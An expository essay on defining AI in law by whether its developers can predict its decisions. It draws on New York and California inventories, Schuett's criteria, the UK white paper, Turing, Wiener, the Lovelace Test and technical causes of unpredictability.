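# Defining AI by whether its developers can predict what it will decide

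## What a legal definition of AI has to do

A law on artificial intelligence (AI) has to define which machines it covers. The definition names a property, called its criterion, and the law covers any machine that has it. There is no agreement on which criterion to use. Under one proposal, a machine counts as AI, or needs special oversight, when its own developers cannot predict what it will decide. The choice of criterion matters because duties to test a system, disclose it or keep a person in charge of it apply only to systems that meet the definition.

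### The New York task force

New York City was an early example of how hard the drafting can be. In August 2017 James Vacca, a member of the City Council, introduced a bill to make city agencies publish the source code of algorithms they used to target services, impose penalties or guide policing. In December the Council dropped the disclosure duties and voted 47 to 0 to create a task force that would recommend how the city should oversee its "automated decision systems". The bill became law in January 2018 and the task force was named in May, according to *Confronting Black Boxes* (Richardson, 2019), a history compiled by advocates and researchers critical of the process.

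Local Law 49 defined an automated decision system as "computerized implementations of algorithms" that people use "to make or assist in making decisions". The New York City Automated Decision Systems Task Force (2019) pointed out in its final report that, read literally, this definition may cover an employee adding up figures with a spreadsheet formula or searching the internet.

The group, which had 17 members and three chairs, disagreed about the definition. Some wanted to keep the broad wording because a narrower one might exclude a system that deserved review. Others thought the broad wording would draw attention away from the systems the Council had in mind and make any recommendation unworkable. The group considered alternatives for months. At a Council hearing in April 2019, nearly a year into the work, the chairs admitted that they still had no agreed definition, and the group never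 reached one.

The wording was only part of the problem. Two task force members, Stoyanovich and Barocas (2019), complained in *Testimony of Julia Stoyanovich and Solon Barocas before New York City Council* that the city had not identified a single system to them. Without examples, it is hard to define which systems a law should cover. The task force eventually reviewed four. Its November 2019 report left the statutory definition alone and proposed criteria for ranking systems by priority, including a tool's complexity, how easily someone can explain it, and whether it can deprive a person of liberty or money.

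The New York City Council's next attempt, *Local Law 35* (2022), was narrower. It covers "algorithmic tools" that materially affect the public's rights, benefits or safety, and excludes spreadsheets and calculators by name. Agencies can evidently apply it, since 19 of them reported 86 tools for 2025, up from 11 agencies and 31 tools in 2022, according to the NYC Office of Technology & Innovation's *Agency Compliance Reporting of Algorithmic Tools* (2026).

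A spreadsheet can have serious effects on people's lives. In Idaho, an assessor for the state's Medicaid programme interviews disabled people about their needs and enters the answers into an Excel spreadsheet, which calculates how much each person can spend on services that year. Richard Eppink, a lawyer who took up the case, told the American Civil Liberties Union that people came to him after their amounts suddenly fell by 20 or 30 percent. They sued, and the parties were still in court more than a decade later, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Idaho's *Memorandum Decision and Order* (2025). The task force members who wanted a broader definition feared that a narrower one would leave out this kind of tool. New York's later exclusion, read plainly, might well do so.

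### Three jobs

Some of the confusion comes from using one clause for several purposes. A definition can name a technology, as a textbook does, so that people know what they are discussing. It can set a law's scope, meaning the systems, models or companies the law applies to. Or it can trigger extra duties for some of the things already in scope, often above a numerical threshold, such as 10^26 arithmetic operations used to train a model.

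New York now treats the first two jobs separately. Alex Foard, a city official, explained at a 2024 hearing recorded by citymeetings.nyc (2024) that not all algorithmic tools are AI and not all applications of AI are algorithmic tools. This follows from the statute. A plain statistical risk score can determine who gets help, while an AI program that only helps the city order office supplies does not. The 2019 priority ranking was an example of the third job, which the task force took up after failing at the second.

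A criterion can suit one of these jobs and fail at another. "Uses machine learning" describes a technology reasonably well, but if it set the scope of a law against unfair benefit cuts, the law would miss a formula that an official wrote by hand and would cover programs that play chess. A count of training operations is a convenient trigger because it is a number, but it doesn't explain what AI is, and a welfare agency's risk score would fall far below the threshold.

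### Schuett's six requirements

*Defining the scope of AI regulations* (Schuett, 2023) lists six requirements for a scope clause, drawn from general principles of EU and US law.

- A definition must not be over-inclusive, that is, cover things the law has no reason to cover. If AI means any system that can achieve goals in the world, the law covers game-playing programs.
- It must not be under-inclusive, that is, miss things it should cover. The same wording leaves out a self-driving car that cannot reliably identify pedestrians, because that car does not achieve its goals.
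- It must be precise enough to give a clear answer in a particular case. Comparing machines with human intelligence does not help when scholars dispute what human intelligence is.
- It must be understandable, at least in principle, to people without expert knowledge. The term "artificial intelligence" looks simple, but popular culture has taught people to picture something human.
- It should be practicable: people should be able to apply it with little effort, using information they normally have. A court could not run a Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in conversation, every time a dispute came up.
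- It should be flexible enough to survive technical progress. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation, once defined AI by its "predictions, recommendations, or decisions", which arguably excludes systems that generate images and other content, as O'Shaughnessy (2022), in *One of the Biggest Problems in Regulating AI*, points out.

Only some of these requirements are legally binding. The ban on over-inclusion comes from the principle of proportionality. Precision and understandability come from legal certainty in the EU and from the vagueness doctrine in the US, under which a statute is invalid if people of ordinary intelligence have to guess at its meaning. Courts can strike down a law that violates such principles, whereas practicability and flexibility are only good legislative practice.

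They also conflict with each other. A definition that lists particular techniques is precise, but it becomes outdated when developers adopt new ones. Limiting a law to complex modern systems makes it easier to enforce, but can exclude simpler systems that cause harm. O'Shaughnessy's example is the algorithm UK regulators used to assign school grades in 2020, after the pandemic had cancelled exams. It relied on decades-old statistical methods, and the outcry ended with senior civil servants resigning. He would start from a broad scope and narrow it only where enforcement or the particular harm requires it.

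Schuett judged existing definitions of AI against his own list of requirements. He found them over-inclusive, under-inclusive and imprecise, and debatable on understandability and practicability. They passed only on flexibility. He recommends that scope clauses name risky techniques, uses and capabilities instead of using the term "AI". Courts cope with many vague words in statutes, but Schuett argues that "AI" is much vaguer than most, and that leaving its meaning to judges only passes the problem to them. He concedes that his ratings are subjective, but a second team got a similar result with a different checklist. *How VADER is your AI?* (Bezerra, Brownlee and colleagues, 2024) tested proposals from the US, the UK, the EU and Brazil against examples of AI, ordinary computing and work outside computing, and rated none of the definitions appropriate for regulation.

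A legal definition of AI also has to be practicable, and California shows what happens when it isn't. A 2023 statute orders the state's technology department to list every "high-risk" automated system in state agencies, meaning one that assists or replaces human discretionary decisions with a legal or similarly significant effect. Although the wording is not especially obscure, none of the 198 agencies that replied, out of 204, reported any such system for the first inventory, the California Department of Technology's *High-Risk Automated Decision System* (2025). Under the same definition, the department's *High-Risk Automated Decision System Inventory* (2026) listed six in use. One was COMPAS, an assessment tool that the corrections department had used for at least a decade, according to KPBS's *California admits using high-risk AI* (2026).

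The difference was that the department had begun to interview the agencies that reported systems. According to an opinion piece in CalMatters (2026), a request for the data behind the first inventory produced one spreadsheet with "no" beside each agency. Richardson (2022), in *Defining and Demystifying Automated Decision Systems*, argues that poor definitions let systems escape scrutiny. That is probably right, but in California systems also escaped scrutiny under a usable definition when agencies applied it to themselves and nobody questioned their answers.

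### Programs, models and systems

Most of the criteria in dispute depend on some idea of how AI differs from other software. In a hand-written program, a person writes the steps. Examples are the summation formula and a rule in California's prisons that bars anyone with a risk score of 5, the highest, from a community reentry programme. Anyone who reads the rule knows what it will do with a given score.

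To build a trained model, developers instead choose a structure with many adjustable numbers, called parameters, and gather examples. A training procedure then repeatedly runs the examples through the structure, measures how far the outputs are from the right answers, and adjusts the parameters to reduce the error. For a language model, the right answer is at first the next piece of a real text. The developers write the procedure and choose the examples, but nobody writes the resulting rule, which is stored in the parameters.

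New York's child welfare agency, for instance, trained a model on about 815,000 records from closed investigations and tested it on another 205,000. The model estimates which children in open investigations are most likely to suffer severe harm within the next 24 months. Each year, staff use the ranking to choose about 3,000 of some 50,000 investigations for an extra review, according to the NYC Office of Technology & Innovation.

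Not all trained models are opaque. A model with a dozen parameters fits in a spreadsheet, and a patient reader can follow it. But GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020, has billions of parameters, and O'Shaughnessy observes that people usually cannot condense the logic of such a system into an explanation its users could follow.

A model is also different from the product built around it. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (Sun, Parker and colleagues, 2026) reviews hundreds of papers and more than 80 regulatory, standards and policy documents, and finds the boundary between "model" and "system" blurred throughout. For today's neural networks, it proposes that a model consists of the trained parameters and the architecture, which is the structure those parameters fill. A system is the model plus other components, including an interface that handles inputs and outputs. For example,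 ChatGPT is a system that contained the model GPT-3.5 in early 2023.

The distinction between a model and the system built around it has mattered in real disputes. Italy's data protection authority banned ChatGPT in 2023 over the personal data used to train it, and lifted the ban after OpenAI added disclosures to the service. The data may have remained embedded in the model, which the disclosures did not change. In China, a court convicted the developers of AlienChat, a chatbot application, of producing obscene material, and attributed the fault to what they had built around the model rather than to the model itself. The distinction also matters when choosing a criterion for defining AI, because the amount of training computation describes a model, while a use such as scoring parolees describes a system.

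### Oversight and the rival criteria

People usually want a legal definition of AI in order to keep humans in charge of what machines do. Oversight here means that the people responsible for a system can know in time what it is doing, judge it correctly, and stop or correct it. Any one of these abilities can be missing even when the others are present.

California illustrates all three tasks. With an inventory that reads zero, the state does not know what its agencies are running. Judging is a separate task. In the last week of 2020, a fraud-detection system paused unemployment benefits for 600,000 Californians, according to KPBS, and somebody then had to work out which of those claims were really fraudulent. Prison counsellors can intervene by overriding a COMPAS score they think misrepresents someone. The same department's other risk tool, the California Static Risk Assessment, calculates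 a score from criminal history, age and gender, and the department cannot change that automated score even if staff judge it wrong. A prisoner who disputes one has to appeal to the county that supplied the criminal record, as the California Department of Technology reports.

An oversight failure is a case in which a system caused or risked harm because one of these parts gave way. A good criterion should pick out the systems where that happens and leave the rest alone, and this is the test for each of the five in contention:

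- Developer unpredictability: the law covers a system when there is a wide gap between what it does and what its own developers, with the tools and time they have, forecast that it would do.
- Autonomy and inference, the EU's approach: the law covers a system that acts with some independence from people and derives from its inputs how to produce its outputs.
- Training compute: the law covers a model when the number of arithmetic operations that went into training it passes a threshold.
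- Capability: the law covers a model or system that can do certain things, such as help an amateur build a weapon.
- Use and company: the law covers particular uses, such as deciding who gets parole, or particular companies, such as the largest developers, whatever the technology.

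## The case for defining AI by what its developers cannot predict

Yuval Noah Harari, the historian who wrote *Sapiens*, is probably the best-known person to tie AI to unpredictability. He complains that companies now call everything "AI", even coffee machines and shoes. He uses a coffee machine to show what he would and wouldn't call AI, for example in The Rich Roll Podcast's *Our AI Future Is Way Worse Than You Think* (2024).

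A machine that makes coffee at the press of a button, following a programmed procedure, is automatic but isn't AI. It would be AI if it watched its owner for weeks, predicted that she wanted an espresso, and made one before she touched anything, because it would have learned something and made a decision. Harari says it is "really an AI" if it then offers her a drink it has invented, which he calls Bestpresso. Such a machine makes decisions and invents ideas by itself, and is "therefore, by definition, something that we cannot predict how it will develop".

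Harari used the same example in Beijing in March 2025, in *AI and the Paradox of Trust* (Harari, 2025), where he called AI "an alien agent and therefore unpredictable and untrustworthy". He argued that a machine counts as AI only if it can learn and change by itself, so an AI may change in ways its designers did not foresee, however they built it. When Korean Air's magazine, Morning Calm (2025), asked him where he would draw the line, he said the crux is "agency". Harari therefore defines AI by learning and deciding, and thinks that unpredictability follows. A law based on whether developers can predict a system's decisions would test for that consequence instead of for learning and deciding.

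But it doesn't follow by definition. If the owner drinks an espresso at eight every morning, the developers of a machine that learns habits can predict with some confidence what it will do at eight tomorrow. The new drink is a better example of unpredictability. Predicting an invention in full means having already invented it, so if the developers could have written down the recipe for Bestpresso, the machine would have added nothing. Harari's real-world example is AlphaGo, the program that beat the champion Lee Sedol at the board game Go in 2016 with strategies that Harari says no human player had ever thought of.

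That argument applies only to the details of what a system decides. AlphaGo's developers could not have listed its moves in advance, but they could be fairly sure that the moves would be legal and aimed at winning. Lawmakers have good reason to care if nobody can predict whether a new drink is safe, but little reason to care if nobody can predict its recipe.

### The British white paper

The UK government's white paper *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (March 2023) comes closest to an official version of the idea. Because AI had no agreed definition, ministers picked the two characteristics they thought "generate the need for a bespoke regulatory response". The first was adaptivity, because trained systems work from patterns that people often cannot easily see, and many become able to make kinds of inference that their programmers did not directly envision. The second was autonomy,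 because some systems make decisions without a person's express intent or ongoing control.

According to the white paper, these together can make it difficult to "explain, predict, or control" what a system produces and to say who is responsible for it. One of its examples is a triage system that suggests treatments to a clinician or directly to a patient. If the advice is wrong and the patient suffers, it may be unclear who is liable. The Law Gazette, a magazine for solicitors, took the government to be concerned with systems whose results "may depart radically from the intentions of the human designer or controller".

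Even so, the white paper used unpredictability as the reason for choosing adaptivity and autonomy, not as the test itself. A regulator applying the definition would look for those two traits without asking developers to predict what their systems would decide. Little depended on the definition anyway, because the government planned no blanket rules for AI and said that it therefore needed no rigid legal definition. Existing regulators would interpret the two traits in their own fields, and the rules would depend on how people used a system. For example, software that spots superficial scratches on machinery could be low-risk even inside critical infrastructure.

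The white paper's five principles, such as safety and fairness, had no statutory force. The government planned to legislate "when parliamentary time allows" to require regulators to consider them. The Conservatives lost office in July 2024, before the approach had much time to develop. In that month's King's Speech, the new Labour government said it would seek legislation for the developers of the most powerful AI models, a category defined by capability rather than unpredictability.

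### Whether a machine can surprise its maker

The underlying dispute dates back at least to 1843, when Ada Lovelace published notes on the Analytical Engine, Charles Babbage's design for a mechanical computer. In the article that introduced the Turing test, Turing (1950) quoted her remark that the engine "has no pretensions to originate anything" and can do "whatever we know how to order it to perform".

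Alan Turing thought a better version of the objection was that a machine can never "take us by surprise". He replied that machines surprised him very often, because he did his calculations in a hurry and took risks with them. He argued that people who think machines cannot surprise us wrongly assume that anyone who knows a fact immediately sees all its consequences. A programmer can write every line of a program and still not know what it will do, because working out the consequences takes effort.

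Turing also described a small program he had set up on the Manchester computer, using only 1,000 units of storage. Given a sixteen-figure number, it returned another within two seconds. Turing defied anyone to learn enough from these replies to predict the answer to a number they had not tried. He had the program, so he could presumably work out any answer with enough patience. It would be odd to call the program AI just because other people couldn't predict its answers. That is a good reason to base a definition on what the developers can predict rather than on what the public can.

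Turing then discussed machines that learn. He wrote that the teacher of such a machine will often be "very largely ignorant of quite what is going on inside", but may still be able to predict its behaviour to some extent. People predict the behaviour of dogs and colleagues in much the same way. Understanding how a machine works is therefore different from predicting what it will do, and a legal definition has to specify which one it means.

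Ten years later, the mathematician Norbert Wiener turned the argument to control. He had in mind IBM's checkers program, which adjusted the weight it gave to different features of a position by reviewing past games. After 10 to 20 hours of play and training, it could beat its programmer. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) concluded that machines "can and do transcend some of the limitations of their designers".

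Wiener conceded that people may in principle be able to understand any machine they build "sooner or later", but they may understand it too late to act. He compared the operator of a fast machine to a patient with ataxia, whose muscles work but who falls over because he cannot sense where his limbs are. The operator can have a working off switch and not know when to use it. For example, a factory owner who programs his plant for maximum output may go bankrupt making bottles he can't sell before he learns that he should have stopped six months earlier.

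Arthur Samuel, the IBM engineer who had written the checkers program, answered in *Science* that September. He wrote that a machine "is not a genie" (reproduced in Today in Science History, *Science Quotes by Arthur L. Samuel*) and that, malfunctions aside, "nothing comes out which has not been put in". He argued that any intentions a machine seems to have are the programmer's, or follow from the programmer's intentions by rules the programmer specified. He seems not to have changed his mind. In *The Future of Automatic Machinery* (Samuel, 1981), he praised another of Wiener's papers as level-headed and contrasted it with later ones such as the 1960 article.

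Samuel and Wiener were partly addressing different questions. Samuel was right that the goal and the learning procedure came from him. But a program that beats its author at checkers has played moves he did not anticipate well enough, and that is sufficient for Wiener's argument. A law on oversight has to deal with both who is responsible for a machine, which Samuel's point helps to settle, and whether anyone can stop it in time, which was Wiener's concern.

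### The Lovelace Test

Bringsjord, Bello and Ferrucci (2001), in *Creativity, the Turing Test, and the (Better) Lovelace Test*, turned the designer's ignorance into a formal criterion. They were trying to find out whether a machine has a mind, not to write a law, and they thought that the Turing test rewarded programmers for tricking judges. A fuller account comes from Bringsjord, in *Is It Possible to Build Dramatically Compelling Interactive Digital Entertainment*, a paper on computer games from the same year. An artificial agent A, designed by a human H, passes the test if and only if:

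1. A produces an output, o.
2. A produced o through processes that it can repeat, and not through a fluke hardware error.
3. Neither H nor anyone with the same knowledge and resources can explain how A produced o by pointing to A's architecture, its knowledge base and its core functions.

The test favours the designer, H, who knows the system's architecture and the contents of its knowledge base, can freeze the system to inspect it, and may take months, or even a year or two, to find an explanation. Outputs caused by hardware flukes or programming mistakes don't count. The 2001 paper gives the example of a factory robot that, through some error, fixes a spare tyre to a car's bumper. Some designers love the result, but nobody would credit the robot with inventing a new kind of car. The blogger tra38 quotes this passage in *The Lovelace Test Responds* (2015).

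Bringsjord's own story-writing program, BRUTUS, fails the test because its developers can explain its output. For example, it produced the sentence "Hart's eyes were like big bleeding suns" because David Ferrucci had written a grammar rule for comparisons and given the program a list of bizarre modifiers to use in them, including "bleeding". He did this because research on readers suggested that bizarre images hold their attention. Bringsjord judged that every system of the time failed in the same way.

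The Lovelace Test depends on whether a machine's designer can explain its output afterwards, not on whether anyone could have predicted it. Bringsjord imagines a theorem-proving program that settles a question mathematicians have struggled with for decades. Presumably nobody could have predicted the proof, but the program still fails the test because its designer can explain every step from the search procedure and the rules of inference. Turing's teacher, by contrast, can predict a good deal of what the machine does but explain very little of it. A law based on the Lovelace Test would therefore cover different machines from a law based on whether developers can predict what their machines will decide.

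Another criticism, reported in *The Lovelace 2.0 Test of Artificial Creativity and Intelligence* (Riedl, 2014), is that no system could pass the test, because anyone with the resources to build a system could explain its output given enough time. On this view, the same is true of systems that learn, since the designer can work out what data must have led to the output. In Riedl's replacement test, a person asks for, say, a story that meets certain conditions and judges whether the machine has met them, regardless of whether its designer can explain the result.

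The criticism depends on what counts as an explanation. If reciting the arithmetic a program carried out is enough, no program will pass the test. If the explanation must identify what made the difference, in terms a person can follow, large language models probably pass on many of their outputs. Bringsjord wrote about systems built on logic and had little faith in machine learning, so his phrase "knowledge-base" does not fit a trained model well. A legislature borrowing the test would have to define "explanation" before anyone could apply it.

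### The responsibility gap

Lawyers and philosophers have argued that a designer's inability to predict a machine's behavior also disrupts the way people assign blame. Liability for negligence generally depends on whether someone could reasonably have foreseen the harm. In *Liability for Distributed Artificial Intelligences* (1996), Curtis Karnow argued that this test would fail because networks of interacting intelligent programs would cause harm in ways nobody could foresee or trace to a culprit. He proposed a registry to certify and insure such programs.

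Andreas Matthias argued in *The Responsibility Gap* (2004) that the makers and operators of learning machines are in principle unable to predict what those machines will do, and therefore cannot fairly take the moral or legal blame. In his view, society must either give the machines up, which he thought unrealistic, or accept that for some harms nobody is responsible in the traditional sense.

### The argument, premise by premise

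These strands combine into an argument for a legal definition. None of the people above set it out in quite this form, but a fair version is:

1. People keep control of a machine by having expectations about it and acting when it departs from them.
2. Some machines do things that even their developers, with the tools and time they have, did not expect.
3. The ordinary rules for tools assume that somebody has reliable expectations, so they fail for such machines.
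4. The purpose of a law on AI is to add what the ordinary rules lack.
5. Therefore a law on AI should cover the machines whose developers cannot predict them.

Premise 1 is close to Wiener's point about ataxia, and it seems right if it requires reliable expectations about the range of things a machine will do and how often it will do them. Oversight does not require a forecast of each output. A casino cannot predict a single spin of a roulette wheel, but it can control the game because it knows the odds and the largest possible payout. Similarly, wording every answer differently does not make a chatbot harder to oversee, but sometimes giving dangerous medical advice does if its developers did not forecast the rate.

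The premise does not mean that predictability is enough for good oversight. A law based on this argument would not cover Idaho's Medicaid spreadsheet, because anyone with a copy could have calculated its results in advance.

Premise 2 is a factual claim, and Harari's evidence for it is social media. Companies set their algorithms to increase the time people spent on a platform, and he says the people in charge did not foresee that the algorithms would do this by promoting hatred. His most serious example is Myanmar, where Facebook's recommendations spread conspiracy theories about the Rohingya minority before and during a campaign of ethnic cleansing. But he adds that even by 2018 the company had only a handful of people moderating content for millions of users there, and that nobody at its headquarters spoke Burmese. Part of that failure was therefore a lack of effort, since a few Burmese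 speakers could have reported what the algorithm was promoting.

A definition therefore has to separate what developers cannot predict from what they have not tried to predict. Otherwise a careless company could turn a simple program into AI by not checking it, just as Turing was surprised by results because he had calculated carelessly. The Lovelace Test suggests a remedy, since it assumes a designer with full access and plenty of time. A statute could similarly set the standard at what competent developers would have predicted after a reasonable effort. Most of the support for premise 2 comes from technical reasons why effort alone may not be enough to predict what trained models will decide.

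Premise 3 is too broad. Harari supports it in the interview *AI Will Take Over Human Systems From Within* by arguing that people decided what every earlier technology would do. He says that whoever invents a printing press decides what to print, and whoever invents an atom bomb decides which cities to bomb, whereas AI starts to make such decisions. But the law has long dealt with things that act unpredictably. The keeper of a tiger generally has to pay for a mauling whether or not anyone could have foreseen it, and employers are liable for many wrongs that their employees commit. Unpredictability rules out only blame that depends on foresight, so legislators can close much of Matthias's gap by deciding in advance who pays for the harm.

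Some of the premise still holds, because compensating people for harm does not replace oversight. People expect a tiger's keeper to cage it as well as pay for any harm it does. If nobody can predict what a machine will do, it makes sense to require someone to watch it, limit what it can reach and be ready to stop it, and ordinary product rules may not require any of that. But Britain's Dangerous Wild Animals Act of 1976 defines dangerous animals by a list of species, not by asking each keeper to predict what an animal will do. A list is easier to apply, and legislators might reasonably want something similar for AI, as the white paper did when it used two traits as stand-ins.

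AI laws have purposes besides the one in premise 4. New York's councillors were worried about secrecy and unfairness in the way agencies treat people, and a predictable formula can be secret and unfair. The premise also leaves out what is at stake. A program may compose tunes that its developers can never predict without giving anyone a reason to regulate it.

The premises support only a narrower rule: among systems that can do serious harm, those whose developers cannot forecast the range of their behaviour need extra oversight. They do not show that unpredictability defines AI, or that it alone should determine which systems a law covers.

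### Agents, tools and the people behind them

One objection is that calling AI an agent excuses the people who design and control it. In *AI is not an agent*, Anoush Margaryan (2025), a visiting fellow at the Oxford Internet Institute, responds to Harari's remark on *The Daily Show* that AI "is not a tool, it is an agent". She argues that an agent acts with forethought and intention and can regulate and reflect on its own conduct, and that machines can't currently do any of these things. She says that calling them agents takes agency away from ordinary people. Citing the philosopher Thomas Fuchs, she adds that this agency really goes to those who design and control the machines, rather than to the machines themselves.

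The worry is serious because Matthias concludes that the makers are not to blame, and a company facing a lawsuit would want to use his argument in its defense. Harari has denied wanting this result. While discussing Myanmar, he said that the key thing "is not to absolve the humans from responsibility", but to understand that the algorithms' decisions had consequences too.

A better reply is that defining AI by what its developers cannot predict does not require anyone to call a machine an agent, just as a wrong forecast does not imply that a storm has intentions. The test is what the developers can predict, and they are identifiable people with legal duties. If they release a system knowing that they cannot predict what it will do, the release itself is a deliberate act, and the law can hold them responsible for it. This reply answers Margaryan's objection only if the statute says that unpredictability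 adds to a developer's duties and is never a defence.

### Unpredictable to whom?

The other main objection is that unpredictability reflects what the observer knows rather than a property of the machine. Turing admitted this when he blamed his surprises on his own arithmetic. The 2001 Lovelace Test paper, in the passage that tra38 quotes, likewise attributes most unintended behaviour to people who are "not smart and careful enough". If so, the same model might count as AI for a start-up that rents it but not for the laboratory that trained it. It might also stop being AI when somebody invents a better forecasting tool, even though the model itself hadn't changed.

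Wiener's article contains the best answer. An overseer has to act while the machine is running, with whatever knowledge people have by then, even if a sufficiently patient observer could perhaps predict any machine. Oversight is a relation between people and a machine, so we should expect the relevant property to depend on the people too. Courts routinely decide whether a danger was foreseeable, which also depends on what people knew at the time. If a new tool let developers reliably forecast a model's behaviour, that would be a good reason to relax the extra duties.

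The answer justifies the criterion but makes it less precise, and precision is one of Schuett's requirements. A company could not tell from the system alone whether the law covered it, and whether it was covered could change from year to year. Because developers who can predict their systems well escape the extra duties, they would also be tempted to exaggerate how well they can do so, and a regulator would need some way to check.

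## Why developers cannot always predict the systems they build

A trained model can surprise even careful developers for at least six reasons. It may pick its outputs partly at random, and computers may round numbers differently from one run to the next. Training produces behaviour that nobody specified. Users and other machines supply inputs that nobody foresaw, and the model may change after release. It may also be better at its task than the people trying to predict it. Some of these matter much more for oversight than others, depending on what the developers need to predict.

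### Decisions, rates and bounds

A developer might want to predict a single decision, such as whether a chatbot will tell a particular user to stop taking a medicine. She might want to predict a rate, such as how many of 10,000 conversations about medicines will include that advice. Or she might want a bound, meaning something the system will never do, whatever anyone types, such as send an order to a pharmacy.

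A system can be predictable in one of these senses and unpredictable in another. In the roulette example, the casino knows the rates and the bound but cannot predict any single result. Anyone with a copy of Idaho's Medicaid formula can calculate one person's amount, but an official who has not run it on everybody may not know how many people will lose a fifth of their support.

Even a well-measured rate doesn't establish a bound. If testers see no dangerous advice in 3,000 independent conversations that resemble real use, they can be about 95 percent confident that the true rate is below 1 in 1,000. At a rate just under that, a service with ten million conversations a day would still give dangerous advice nearly 10,000 times a day. Reliable bounds usually come from limiting what a system can access. Developers don't need to predict a chatbot's decisions to know that it cannot order from a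 pharmacy it has no connection to.

The parts of oversight rely on different predictions:

- Knowing in time what a system is doing depends mostly on rates. Overseers usually can't read everything, so they use expected rates to decide where to look, how many reviewers to hire and when a change in the numbers should worry them.
- Judging a decision is easiest for a reviewer who could have predicted it. Otherwise she has to check it on its merits, or fall back on how often similar decisions have turned out well, which is again a rate.
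- Stopping or correcting a system depends on a bound. The system must not do anything irreversible before a person can react, and must not interfere with the off switch. Good behaviour on average is not enough for this.

### Randomness and rounding

A language model calculates a probability for every possible next token (a word or part of a word), and the surrounding program then picks one at random according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how often the program picks a token other than the most likely one. Developers know the exact probability of each next token, but to find out how likely a certain kind of answer is, they generally have to generate many answers and count how many are of that kind.

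Language models often give different answers to the same question even at temperature zero, where the program always takes the most likely token and so should give the same answer each time. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by the AI company Thinking Machines in September 2025, reports that a version of the language model Qwen3 produced 80 different answers when given the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave the physicist's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City".

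The differences come from rounding. Computers store these numbers with a limited number of digits, so the order of additions affects the result. If a computer adds 0.1 to 10^20 and then subtracts 10^20, it gets 0, because rounding removes the 0.1. If it does the subtraction first, it gets 0.1. A server processes requests from several users together in a batch, and the size of the batch can change the order in which the hardware adds numbers. The model's probabilities therefore shift very slightly with the load on the server. When two tokens are almost tied, a slight shift can change which one the model picks, and the rest of the answer continues from a different token.

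Thinking Machines rewrote the relevant operations so that the order no longer depended on the batch, and all 1,000 answers were identical. The new version was slower, taking 42 seconds in a separate test for a job that had taken 26, though the company had not tried very hard to optimise it. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a similar fix. In 50 trials per test, the normal mode produced up to 18 different outputs, while the deterministic mode produced only one in each test.

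Developers can make a model's answers repeatable by removing both randomness and rounding differences, if they accept the trade-offs. A developer who has run the Feynman prompt once then knows what the same model will answer next time, but she still doesn't know how it will answer a prompt she has never run.

### Rules that nobody wrote

Another source of surprise is training itself, so developers cannot switch it off. Many rules fit the same training examples, and developers do not choose which one the system learns. These rules give roughly the same results on cases like those in the data, but may give very different results elsewhere.

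*Liability Regimes in the Age of AI* (Fernández Llorca, Charisi and colleagues, 2022), a study from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, describes two ways a trained model can produce errors its developers did not predict. First, the training data may include too few examples of some situations. For example, a vision system trained on few images of objects under a certain kind of lighting may make unexpected errors under that lighting. Second, the model may overfit, which means it follows accidental features of its training examples so closely that it does badly on new ones. In both cases, a barely noticeable change in the input can cause an abrupt change in the output. Attackers exploit this by adding invisible noise to images.

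Fernández Llorca and colleagues stress that unpredictability also affects "frozen" systems, whose parameters no longer change, although lawyers often associate it with machines that keep learning. They add that badly designed hand-written rules can fail on new cases too. But somebody can read hand-written rules and look for the gap, which is rarely possible with a large neural network.

### Inputs, other agents and later changes

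Developers cannot solve this problem by testing every input, because a system that accepts free text has far too many. A message of 20 tokens, drawn from a vocabulary of 50,000, can take about 10^94 forms. Developers therefore test a sample and hope that real use resembles it, but some users deliberately look for inputs that the sample missed.

The input may also come from another machine. Suppose one bookseller's program always prices a book 1 percent below a rival's copy, and the rival's program always charges 30 percent more than the first seller. Each round multiplies the price by 0.99 × 1.3, or about 1.29, so a £20 book costs more than £3,000 after 20 rounds. Each developer could say exactly how her own program would respond to any price, but she could not foresee this result without knowing the other's rule. Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unpredictability of AI*, quotes Rahwan and Cebrian on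 behaviour that appears "only through interaction with the world and with other agents". The booksellers' programs suggest that this can happen even when neither program learns.

A system can also change after its developers forecast its behavior. Some models carry an internal state from one input to the next, so the same input can produce different outputs at different times. Notes that a chatbot keeps about a user have a similar effect. Further training changes the model's parameters and can suddenly erase things it learned earlier, which engineers call catastrophic forgetting. Two copies of a product that learn in different places may come to behave so differently that testing one is not a reliable way to predict the other.

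Fernández Llorca and colleagues doubt that learning after release will be the main problem for dangerous products, because safety regulators are unlikely to allow it where it could affect certified behaviour. They report a preliminary consensus against it for vehicles. Their reasoning seems right for cars, but it is less reassuring for software whose developers add memory so that it will adapt to each user.

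### The chess engine

The last cause is the system's skill. The science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge ran into this problem when he tried to write about a human with amplified intelligence. The editor John Campbell rejected the story with a letter that began "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." *Vingean uncertainty*, an entry in Arbital, an online reference work on AI alignment, quotes Vinge's account and explains the problem using the example of Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov.

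Deep Blue's programmers built a program that played chess better than they did, so they could not predict its every move. If one of them could have, she could have played as well as Deep Blue by making those moves herself.

As with AlphaGo, the developers still knew that the system would try to win, and they could be more confident that it would succeed as it became stronger. In an essay on Read the Sequences, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, compares this to a friend driving him to the airport in a strange city. He can predict that they will reach the airport without being able to predict the turns.

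A program that picked moves at random would also be hard to predict, and Arbital uses an imaginary player called RandomBlue to show how it would differ from Deep Blue. Before each move, an observer writes down how likely she thinks Deep Blue is to play each legal option. RandomBlue then picks its move at random using those probabilities. She therefore has the same expectations about each player's next move, but different expectations about how the game will go. A move she thought unlikely is probably a blunder if RandomBlue plays it. If Deep Blue plays it, the program has probably found something she missed, and she should expect it to do even better than she had thought.

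A law that measures surprise one decision at a time would treat the two players alike. Human reviewers have a similar problem. A doctor who gets an unexpected recommendation from a diagnostic system has to decide whether it detected something she missed or made a mistake, and she can't tell which from her surprise alone.

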